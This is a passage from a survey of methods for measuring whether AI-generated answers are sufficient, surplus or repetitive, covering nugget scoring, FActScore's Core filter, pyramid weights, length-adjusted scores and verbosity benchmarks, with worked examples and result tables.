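2. A model trained to recognise entailment checks whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from. A set proportion of the claims that Core keeps must pass.
3. The model compares the claims in pairs. If either claim implies the other, Core can keep only one of them.
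4. Another model weights each claim by how informative it is, and claims that follow from something trivially true of the topic drop out.
5. An optimisation program chooses the permitted set of claims with the greatest total weight.
6. The fact-checker checks only the chosen claims, and the score is the share that have support.

To weight claims, an evaluator or a language model first writes a list of trivial statements, such as that a person exists or is famous. A claim's weight is −log P, where P is the claim's highest probability given any one of these statements. In the library example, if "it is open on Saturdays" has a probability of 0.5 and "it opens at 10 on Saturdays" has a probability of 0.1, their weights are 0.69 and 2.30. The second claim implies the first, so Core keeps only one of them, the second, because it has the greater weight.

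Equal weights would not work as well. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model splits a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into increasingly specific claims: he was a pilot, he was the Command Module Pilot, he had that role on Apollo 11, and he had it in 1969. Each claim implies the ones before it, so Core can keep only one. With equal weights, it could keep "he was a pilot" and discard the more specific claims.

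The weights also penalize answers that cover every possibility. A text that says a coin landed heads and that it landed tails would normally score 50%. The two claims can't both be true of one toss, so the combined claim "heads and tails" is very improbable and has a large weight. Core selects the combined claim, which is false, and the text scores 0.

To test Core, Jiang and colleagues trained small language models to write bad biographies. They wrote a few sample texts by hand, some full of trivial statements and others repeating easy facts and listing alternatives for uncertain ones. They then trained the models on more texts that Mistral-7B produced in the same styles. The next table compares ordinary text from Mistral-7B with text from the versions trained to be trivial or repetitive. It shows the percentage of claims that were supported, first without Core and then with it.

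| Subject and base score | Ordinary, without | Ordinary, with | Trivial, without | Trivial, with | Repetitive, without | Repetitive, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 | 49.6 | 83.0 | 36.2 | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 | 61.3 | 84.8 | 29.6 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| Culture, FActScore | 81.5 | 79.7 | 88.7 | 40.4 | 87.9 | 26.4 |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 | 78.3 | 86.7 | 53.7 | 84.9 | 32.7 |
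| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 | 71.3 | 83.6 | 4.2 | 87.3 | 1.8 |

The bad texts scored higher than the ordinary ones in every row without Core, and far lower with it. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 82.2% on biographies after learning to write trivial statements, and Core cut that to 0.7%. Ordinary text usually lost only a few points, but medical answers lost 12, so some of their original score must have come from claims that were obvious or overlapped with others.

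In another experiment, a model falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies. Adding enough trivial or repetitive sentences raised the falsified biographies' FActScores above those of the originals, but this never happened with Core.

These tests used extreme texts, and no human readers judged whether Core kept the right claims, but they show that the filter removes most of the benefit of padding. The choice of entailment model seems to matter little, since scores for individual texts from three such models correlated at 0.98 to 0.99.

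However, Core doesn't measure repetition. If a text repeats one true and informative fact ten times, Core keeps one copy and the text scores 100%. The repetitive texts in the experiments must have scored badly because of what remained after filtering, which was mostly unsupported detail or, in some cases, perhaps nothing. For the library question, Core would reduce C's nine statements to three, all true, and give it the same 100% as A. This is fairer than giving C a bonus, but the score still doesn't show that C repeats itself.

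Huang's semantic entropy, a later measure of variety among extracted claims, also fails to detect repetition when every fact is repeated equally often. C's nine claims form three groups of equal size, so their entropy is the same as that of A's three separate claims. Entropy falls only if the repeats make some groups larger than others, as when an answer gives the opening time seven times and the other facts once each.

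### Duplicates in the answer key

The AARP key, which Lin and Demner-Fushman reproduce, contains the nuggets "Receives millions for product endorsements" and "Receives millions from product endorsements". They seem to express the same fact, and the second may be a mistake. Each has a weight of 0.1 in the ten-assessor pyramid.

An answer that mentions the endorsements once matches both, so it gets a length allowance of 200 characters instead of 100. The duplicate also inflates weighted recall. The weights in the full list add up to 3.9, so the endorsements earn 0.2/3.9, or 5.1%. If an editor merged the two and kept the weight of 0.1, they would earn 0.1/3.8, or 2.6%. With the duplicate, the endorsements count as much as the work of AARP's volunteers, which has a weight of 0.2.

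Duplicating such a minor fact has little effect on the score, but duplicating a vital nugget would distort it more. The key for AARP has four vital nuggets, so an answer that gives only AARP's size as an organisation for older people has a recall of 1/4 under the original scoring. If the key listed that fact twice, the same answer would have a recall of 2/5, and an answer that gave only the other three vital facts would drop from 3/4 to 3/5. The repeated fact would therefore count twice as much as each of the other vital facts.

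Some nuggets overlap without being duplicates. The answer key for AARP has separate vital nuggets for being the largest organisation for seniors and for being the largest with paying members. Neither implies the other, so both belong in the list. But if an answer says only "the largest organisation", the assessor must decide whether it matches one, both or neither.

In the pyramid method, an SCU can have at most one contributor from each model summary, so a writer who repeats a fact can't raise its weight. This was already a rule in 2005, and the organisers changed the annotation software to enforce it for 2006. The rule doesn't stop annotators from creating two SCUs with similar meanings. Nenkova and colleagues note that a pyramid might contain such a pair with different weights, so two annotators could find much the same content in a summary and still give it different scores.

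An answer key written by more people has more overlap to resolve. Dang and Lin considered asking several assessors to write separate nugget lists for each question, which would have shown whether one assessor had missed something. They decided against it because it would have taken too much work to align the lists and decide how to treat nuggets that differed in size, shared some content or implied one another.

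### Merging nuggets automatically

Language models can now do this alignment, though it takes a lot of computation. Crucible, an answering system that Dietz and colleagues built around nuggets, produces several versions of the same nugget when a fact appears in several documents. A model compares nuggets in pairs to find paraphrases, and the system merges the highest-confidence pairs until it reaches the desired number of nuggets. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of documents. Dietz and colleagues list this among the system's most computationally demanding steps and suggest text-matching techniques that need less computation for larger collections.

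They also rank a nugget higher when it has many paraphrases, on the assumption that a fact found in many documents matters more. This resembles pyramid weights, but pyramid writers choose independently what to include. Web pages and news reports often copy one another, so a fact can be frequent only because one source was widely copied.

Dietz and colleagues don't report how accurately the model recognises paraphrases, but they measure repetition in the finished reports. They give the share of sentences that contain any nugget from a human-prepared key, and the share that add new relevant information according to that key, which they call sentence novelty. Dividing the second share by the first gives a rough idea of how often a relevant sentence added something new.

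| System | Sentences with a key nugget | Sentences with a new key nugget | Second as share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible, without final check | 80.5% | 24.7% | 31% |
| Crucible, with final check | 82.6% | 33.0% | 40% |
| Best system from the 2024 task | 46.8% | 24.3% | 52% |
| GINGER, which groups passages by topic | 21.9% | 14.9% | 68% |

Crucible merges paraphrased nuggets and drops any sentence that has the same main words as another. Even so, roughly two-thirds of its relevant sentences added no new nugget without the final check, and three-fifths with it. Its high share of relevant sentences therefore makes the reports look more informative than they are.

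Some of those sentences may add new facts but count as repeats because the key's nuggets are broader than the facts in the answer. For example, if the key has one nugget about a lawsuit and the report has separate sentences about the date, the court and the damages, only the first sentence counts as new. The figures don't show how many sentences were of this kind, so they give only an upper limit on repetition.

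Merging nuggets by entailment can also group different facts together. "Open from 10 to 4" implies both "opens at 10" and "closes at 4", so all three can end up in one group under Huang's one-way grouping rule. Requiring each claim to imply the other would keep the opening and closing times separate, but it would leave "open from 10 to 4" in the key as a third unit that overlaps with both.

The accuracy of models that detect entailment also varies with the material. Huang trained one on claims extracted from Wikipedia summaries, and it was right 99.1% of the time on similar material. On two general collections of sentence pairs, its accuracy was 83.3% and 72.0%, while the best existing models reached about 94% or more on both. An evaluator should therefore test a model on the kind of nuggets it will be used to merge.

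### A distinct-unit rate

None of the scores so far isolates repetition within an answer, but a simple ratio can:

distinct-unit rate = distinct units in the answer / all units stated, repeats included

The library answers score as follows:

| Answer | Distinct units | Units stated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (concise) | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| B (three vital nuggets, one okay nugget and four facts outside the key) | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
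| C (each of the three vital nuggets three times) | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |

The rate separates C from the others and needs no answer key. B keeps full marks because its extra facts are surplus, which precision measures. An answer can have a perfect rate and contain nothing useful, so the rate is only meaningful alongside recall and precision.

The share of distinct units, like other ratios of units, depends on how the evaluator divides the text. Suppose an answer gives the opening hours twice and one other fact once. If the hours count as one unit, two of the three units are distinct, or 0.67. If the opening and closing times count as separate units, three of the five are distinct, or 0.60.

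When one fact entails another, their order determines whether the second one stated is a repeat. In "The library is open on Saturdays. It opens at 10 that day", each sentence tells the reader something new. In the reverse order, the second sentence adds nothing. An evaluator should therefore read from the beginning and count a unit as a repeat only if it follows from what the answer has already said. By this rule, 2/2 units are new in the first order and 1/2 in the second. A filter like Core, which ignores order, would keep one unit in both cases.

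Splitting sentences into claims can create entailed units that no reader would notice. A model split one sentence by Collins's biographer into four claims that build on one another. The share of claims counted as new is 1/4 if the list starts with the most specific claim, because the other three then look like repeats, and 4/4 if it starts with the most general. Removing entailed claims within each sentence before comparing sentences would prevent this, but it would also miss the occasional sentence that does repeat itself.

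Core and Huang's measure both compare units in pairs, which can also miss repeats. If an answer says that the library opens at 10 and stays open for six hours, a later statement that it closes at 4 is redundant. The closing time follows only from the two earlier facts together, so the evaluator has to compare each new unit with all the earlier ones taken together.

Recaps are harder to score because the rate treats all repeats as equally wasteful. A 20-fact guide to using the library might end by restating the hours and the rule about cards. With 20 distinct units out of 23, its rate would be 0.87, though the recap may be the only part that a hurried visitor reads. If A ended with the same recap, its rate would be 3/6, or 0.50, and the visitor would gain nothing from reading two sentences twice. The rate sensibly ranks the guide above A, but only because the guide is longer. Three pointless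 repeats in the middle of the guide would also give it 0.87.

An evaluator could exempt closing summaries, but that would reward systems for ending every answer with one, even when the answer is short. A better approach is to record where each repeat occurs and have a person or model judge whether it helps the reader, much as BioACE's labels separate required from unnecessary sentences. The judge would have to consider the answer's length and purpose. For example, repeating a warning about a dangerous dose could be useful even in a short medical answer.

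## Whether the counts measure quantity or only length

Surplus facts make an answer longer, and so do repeats and plain wordiness. A score that moves with all three may be tracking length and little else. One way to find out is to change an answer in a single respect and see which scores move. A set of measures that captures quantity should pass four tests:

1. Rewording the answer at greater length changes nothing.
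2. Removing a required fact lowers sufficiency and nothing else.
3. Adding an unneeded fact raises surplus and nothing else.
4. Repeating a fact raises redundancy and nothing else.

### Four changes to one answer

Suppose a new answer to the library question consists of five true statements of 70 characters each. Three give the vital facts, one says that the building dates from 1911, and one repeats the opening time. The table shows the answer's original scores and its scores when it is reworded at twice the length, when the closing time is removed, and when the opening time is stated a third time.

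| Score | Original answer | Reworded | Required fact removed | Unneeded fact added | Fact repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 350 | 700 | 280 | 420 | 420 |
| Strict vital recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modified pyramid score | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Original pyramid score | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TREC F-score | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
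| Precision against the key | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| FActScore, no penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FActScore, with penalty | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| F1@64 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Distinct-unit rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

These figures assume perfect splitting and matching. For the pyramid scores, the three vital facts are SCUs of weight 4, the two okay facts are SCUs of weight 2, and repeats don't add to the summary's size. Repeats count in FActScore and F1@64 but not in precision. The TREC F-score uses β = 3.

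Strict vital recall and the modified pyramid score change only when the answer loses a required fact, so they pass as measures of sufficiency. The other scores fail in different ways:

- The original pyramid score falls both when a required fact disappears and when an unneeded one appears, so a low score could mean either.
- The TREC F-score moves in every column because it uses length in place of precision, and it gives the same 0.96 for an unneeded fact as for a repeat.
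- Precision drops when the closing time disappears, although the answer has no more surplus than before.
- FActScore without the penalty never moves, because every statement is true.
- FActScore with the penalty and F1@64 both rise when the answer gains an unneeded fact or a repeat, because here they depend only on the number of true statements.
- The distinct-unit rate rises when the answer gains an unneeded fact, because the existing repeat becomes a smaller share of the total.

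Recall and the modified pyramid score pass because their denominators come from the references, which stay the same whatever the answer contains. Precision and the distinct-unit rate divide by the size of the answer, so almost any change to the answer changes their value. Plain counts of unneeded facts and repeats avoid this. The original answer has one of each, and each count rises to two only when the answer gains another item of that kind. Strict vital recall and these two counts therefore pass all four tests together. However, plain counts are harder to compare across answers of different sizes, since one repeat in a five-statement answer is worse than one in a fifty-statement report.

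Real tools can fail tests that the formulas pass, because a longer wording may lead a model to extract different units or cause the matcher to miss a fact. Wanner and colleagues in effect ran the second test on real text with their deletions, and Jiang and colleagues ran the fourth with their repetitive biographies. The first test would be just as easy to run by having a writer expand answers without adding facts and then scoring both versions.

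### Terse and wordy systems in Voorhees's pilot

Most evidence on length comes from comparing systems that differ in many other ways. In Voorhees's pilot, the systems' average answer length ranged from about 34 characters to more than 1,236. She set β to 5 for the main ranking and also ranked the systems with two lower values.

| System | Average characters | Rank, β = 5 | Rank, more weight on precision | Rank, most weight on precision |
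|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1,236.5 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| A | 1,121.2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| F | 935.6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 533.9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 281.8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| G | 164.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 84.7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| H | 33.7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

With β at 5, systems that wrote longer answers tended to rank higher, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.55. But the system with the longest answers came sixth, and G beat two systems that wrote at least three times as much. When precision had the most weight, the correlation was about −0.07, and G came first.

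The last ranking is not necessarily the best one. The assessors gave F the highest overall mark, followed by A, and gave C and H the lowest. The rankings that favour precision put G above F, and B below both C and H. Removing the link with length therefore moved the scores away from the assessors' opinions. But those opinions leaned towards coverage, because the overall mark gave content much more weight than organisation. Eight systems are also too few to settle the matter.

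### Readers' preferences and length-normalised scores

Human opinion is a doubtful standard here, because people may prefer longer texts. Liu and colleagues had crowd workers rate summaries of 100 news articles by 12 systems on a scale from 1 to 5. In one condition, the workers saw only the summaries. In another, they also saw the article and judged whether each summary covered its important information. In a third, they judged how similar each summary was to a human-written reference. The table shows how each system's average rating correlated with the length of its summaries.

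| Judgment | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Preference without seeing the article | 0.833 |
| Coverage of the article | 0.875 |
| Similarity to the reference | −0.550 |
| ACU score, adjusted for length | −0.296 |

Some workers rated the summaries without seeing the article, so they could not have known what a summary left out. Their ratings still had a correlation of 0.926 with the coverage ratings, which may therefore have reflected a preference for longer summaries. The coverage ratings had almost no correlation with the adjusted ACU score.

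That adjustment is the best-known attempt to take length out of a unit score. If f is the share of the reference's ACUs that a summary contains, the adjusted score is

f × exp(min(0, (1 − s/r)/α))

where s and r are the numbers of words in the summary and the reference. A summary no longer than the reference keeps its full score. A longer one loses part of it, and a smaller α makes the loss greater.

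All 12 systems wrote summaries that were longer, on average, than the references. Across the systems, the unadjusted score correlated with length at about 0.76, and the adjusted score at about 0.06. For example, a system called GSum, with summaries of 78 words, scored 44.5 before the adjustment, while one called GLOBAL, with summaries of 56 words, scored 36.4. After the adjustment, GSum led by only 34.9 to 34.1.

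Liu and colleagues chose α to make the correlation near zero, so the low correlation is not evidence that the adjusted score measures quantity better. If longer summaries do contain more of the required information, the adjustment also removes part of a real difference. The adjusted score also fails the first test, because a summary that says the same things in more words loses credit once it is longer than the reference.

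The unadjusted score reflects more than length, though. In a smaller comparison, summaries by GPT-3 and by an older model, BART, both averaged 69.5 words, but GPT-3's contained 26.8% of the ACUs and BART's contained 36.7%. The workers nevertheless rated GPT-3's summaries higher for coverage.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the adjustment assumes longer summaries contain more, which isn't true when a model gets stuck repeating itself. In QAPyramid they therefore penalize repetition separately, by multiplying the score by the share of the text that isn't repetition. They also count only the non-repetitive words as s in the length penalty. Setting α to 6 cut the score's correlation with the length of the non-repetitive text from 0.27 to −0.01.

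A 100-word summary with a 50-word reference keeps exp(−1/6), or about 85%, of its score if none of it is repetition, and 50% if half of it is. Llama-3-8B's summaries averaged 273 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) and sometimes repeated text in a loop. Its score fell from 0.54 before the two penalties to 0.40 after them, which moved it from fourth place among ten systems to last. Reporting the two penalties separately, rather than only their product, would show whether a system lost credit for repetition or for length.

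### Do longer answers still score higher?

The same question matters more now that answers are longer. The 2026 TREC task allowed 1,024 words per answer, up from 400. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), one participating team's report, notes that nuggets reward factual density. The organisers also compared answers in pairs, so answers had to be readable as well as dense with facts. Another team's report, *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), found that longer answers tended to have higher nugget coverage, and suggests that the fully automatic part of the evaluation may favour them. But it also points out that the systems differed in design as well as length.

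Asking the same model for answers of different lengths gives a cleaner comparison. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares two models' responses to 406 clinical scenarios under concise, default and detailed prompts. The median response grew from about 506 characters with the concise prompt to 1,905 with the detailed one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max. Both models' scores against a list of criteria rose with length.

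A detailed response may score higher because it contains more of what the criteria require, and a measure of sufficiency should detect that. The prompt changed both content and length, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers also reported scores for ten models after subtracting an estimated effect of length. They had estimated that effect from only two models, so they present the adjusted scores as a check and don't claim to have removed the influence of length.

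*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to separating length from content. Six language-model judges marked six sets of answers against lists of criteria. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. Three of the sets came from a model that wrote about 230 characters per answer, and three from one that wrote about 520. The two models' averages were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868, whereas the wordier model should have scored higher if the judges had rewarded length itself. The three sets of shorter answers ranged from 0.790 to 0.934, although they were nearly the same length.

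The likely explanation is that a writer who covers more criteria usually needs more words, while a wordy style alone doesn't raise the score. The comparison of two models is strong evidence against a large bonus for length, but it can't rule out a small one. The terse model may have been better at the task, which could have cancelled out a small advantage for longer answers.

Shortening an answer can also remove much more text than required content. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studied how a stored note that the user prefers short answers affects a model's answers, checking them for items critical to the user's decision and for optional items. The next table gives results for three of the five models, without and with the note.

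| Model | Median words | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 → 84 | 88% → 70% | 45% → 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 → 152 | 96% → 89% | 61% → 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 → 144 | 94% → 87% | 57% → 41% |

Gemini's answers lost 82% of their words, but only about a fifth of their critical items and half of their optional ones. The researchers had wrongly predicted that models would cut both kinds equally. A word count would have shown only that the answers were shorter. Counting critical and optional items separately shows that the models mostly dropped what users could do without, but also that some users missed information they needed.

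Most of the extra omissions were associated with shorter answers. But when the researchers compared answers of the same length, the note still raised the chance of missing a critical item by 10 percentage points for Gemini and 6 for DeepSeek. The estimate for GLM was 4 points, which could be due to chance. Answers of equal length can therefore differ in sufficiency, depending on what the writer was trying to do.

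### Comparing an answer with the shortest sufficient one

Some questions need so little that an evaluator can write out the shortest sufficient answer and treat everything beyond it as excess. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, did this for 304 prompts in a benchmark called YapBench. It has 60 empty or unclear messages, for which the right response is a brief request for clarification or an acknowledgment, 126 factual questions with very short answers, and 118 requests for one line of code. For "Who wrote 1984?", the baseline is "George Orwell", 13 characters long. The score for each prompt is

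excess = max(0, characters in the response − characters in the baseline)

A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in the three categories. Among 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest, had the lowest score, at 22.7 characters. GPT-5.2 scored 86.8, mostly because its median excess was 190 characters on unclear messages, compared with 49.5 on factual questions and 21 on code. Verbosity had a weak positive correlation with release date (0.21 across 57 models).

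YapBench doesn't check whether an answer is right. For the capital of Australia, "Sydney" would get a perfect score because it is shorter than "Canberra". This is a small problem within the benchmark, because Borisov and colleagues chose questions they considered trivial for any modern model, but it would be a large one elsewhere. With the 18-word answer A as the baseline for the library question, the reply about the much-loved building has an excess of only 14 characters, although it contains nothing the visitor asked for.

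Excess length fails the first test as a measure of surplus and can't distinguish an unneeded fact from a repeat. Its one advantage over the TREC allowance is that its baseline is written for each question and allows only the length needed to answer it. The TREC allowance gives every matched nugget 100 characters, even if fewer would do. Ghafari and colleagues' ConCISE avoids writing baselines by compressing the answer itself, but Borisov and colleagues object that this ties the result to the original answer instead of to what the question requires.

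Their method works partly because they revised or dropped any prompt on which reviewers kept disagreeing about the shortest sufficient answer. That leaves out most requests for an explanation or advice, where people are most likely to disagree about how much is enough.

### Asking a model to judge quantity directly

A model can judge a whole answer without a key or a baseline. In *Not What, But How*, Llama 3.1 8B labeled whether responses to questions from Reddit gave adequate information without unnecessary detail or omissions. Two people then checked 150 of its yes-or-no labels for quantity, and one accepted 71% while the other accepted 82%. Judging by how often the two agreed, they seem to have both accepted only about 69% of the labels. They saw each label before deciding, so they may have accepted some that they would not have chosen themselves.

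These figures are poor for diagnosing single answers. For comparison, GPT-4o agreed with crowd workers on 90% of nugget matches in Abbasiantaeb and colleagues' study. The tasks and models differed, and a newer judge would probably do better than Llama 3.1 8B. But the question about quantity is also harder, because the judge has to decide what the asker needs and check for both omissions and excess in one verdict.

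The verdict is also hard to use, because someone trying to improve the answer can't tell from a "no" whether to add or delete facts. Asking the judge for two verdicts, one listing the missing facts and the other the unneeded ones, would solve this, but the judge would then be writing something close to an answer key.

Direct judges may also have a bias towards length. Borisov and colleagues cite several studies in which GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred longer answers of similar quality. One of these, by Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), attributes this preference mainly to the extra information in longer answers. If so, GPT-4 would be mostly rewarding extra information, whether or not anyone needed it, rather than extra words.

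### Length and practical success

The right size for an answer also depends on what its reader can do with it. In the block-building experiment by VanderHoeven and colleagues, message length was almost unrelated to whether the builder then made the correct move.

The researchers also divided each model's messages into four bands by length, because a near-zero correlation could hide a pattern in which very short and very long messages both do badly. The shortest band was not reliably worse than the rest. The long messages that led the weaker builder, GPT-4.1 mini, into mistakes came from an untrained Qwen model and were up to 601 words long. GPT-5.4 mini's instructions to the same builder never exceeded 41 words.

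The researchers conclude that the stronger builder is more sensitive to what a message says than to how much it says, but their data support this only weakly. The number of details a message got right, out of colour, size and layer, correlated with correctness at 0.06 to 0.07. That is clearly above zero but small, so neither length nor this simple count of correct details explains much about whether a particular move succeeds.

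### The asker behind the question

All four tests depend on the evaluator already knowing which facts are required, but these can differ between people who ask the same question. A newcomer to the library needs all three vital facts, while a regular visitor who knows the hours may ask only to confirm that nobody needs a card. A fixed key sets the same requirements for both. TREC's "Other" questions showed that the requirements can change even within one series of questions.

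Keys written by language models have the same weakness. For the 2024 TREC task, Pradeep and colleagues gave GPT-4o the search query and documents, and told it to "prefer nuggets that provide more interesting information", without specifying who should find them interesting. A pupil writing one paragraph about African rulers and the slave trade would need a very different answer from a historian checking a detail, even if both entered the same query.

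VanderHoeven and colleagues' formal account of their building task takes the listener's knowledge into consideration. In simplified form, it rates a message by

(facts in the message that the speaker knows) / (facts in the message, plus facts that the speaker knows and the board doesn't yet show)

where the denominator counts each fact once. Suppose a speaker knows three facts that the board doesn't show. Giving two of them scores 2/3. If another player then places a block that makes the third fact visible, the same message scores 2/2, because the listener no longer needs to hear it.

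The formula still gives a single number, so different faults can get the same score. Omitting one of four needed facts scores 3/4, and so does giving all three needed facts plus one that the speaker doesn't know to be true. It also doesn't penalise restating something already visible on the board, since that adds equally to the numerator and denominator. Its main limitation is that it relies on a board everyone in the task can see, whereas an evaluator rarely has such a record of what a person asking a question already knows.

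One practical reply is to write the key for the particular person asking. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues evaluated personalised conversational search and tied their nuggets to a specific point in a specific conversation, so assessors can take earlier turns into account. This takes more work, because a key written for one person can't be reused for everyone who types the same question. The evaluator also has to distinguish what people like from what they need. Someone who prefers short answers still needs the critical items that models dropped in *Remembered as Brief*.

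Even a reader who shares the answer key's general aim may value facts outside it. In *Insider Knowledge* (2026), researchers gave the Crucible system the same nuggets that the evaluator would use. Nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%, and with an additional filter, scores for recall, nugget density, relevance and citations reached 0.97 to 0.99. When the researchers read the reports, they disagreed about whether the high-scoring reports or the ordinary ones contained more relevant facts. Some appreciated the ordinary report's wide range of figures on court cases and settlements.

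A neutral category for optional facts, like Voorhees's okay nuggets, helps with disagreements like this. An evaluator could put the court figures there and let the writer choose whether to include them. But the category covers only facts the key's author thought of, and if it were very large, an answer could include a lot of optional material without penalty.

### Reading effort and uncounted content

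Units also differ in how much effort they take to read. The key for Christopher Reeve has the nuggets "actor" and "human embryo research activist", which are 5 and 27 characters long without spaces. Each adds one to a count of facts and 100 characters to the length allowance. Pradeep and colleagues limit this variation by asking for nuggets of 1 to 12 words, but a short statement of an unfamiliar idea may still take longer to understand than a long statement of a familiar one.

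Some useful text contains no separate fact. A nervous visitor may be glad to read "Don't worry, the staff are used to first-time visitors", which a program would probably discard or count as surplus. A more serious problem is that an answer might list every step of a calculation correctly and still leave the reader lost, because it doesn't explain why one step leads to the next. An evaluator can add "explains why" to the key as a unit, but judging whether an explanation works is much harder than matching a closing time.

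*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) gives some evidence that such text can help. Students showed less understanding after longer replies from an AI tutor, and were more often confused again. But replies with concrete elaboration went with better understanding, even after the researchers accounted for length, which suggests that an evaluator who treated all elaboration as surplus would penalise something useful. The study doesn't show that shortening replies would help, because the researchers didn't set the length of the replies and students who were already struggling may have received longer ones.

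Reporting length beside the counts is the simplest way to track reading effort. Liu and colleagues recommend treating length as a separate aspect of quality, partly because some readers want a brief summary and others an informative one. Length also shows a change that the counts, by design, do not measure. When the library answer in the first table doubles in length without any change in content, its recall, its one unneeded fact and its one repeat stay the same. The visitor has twice as much to read, but only the character count changes, from 350 to 700.
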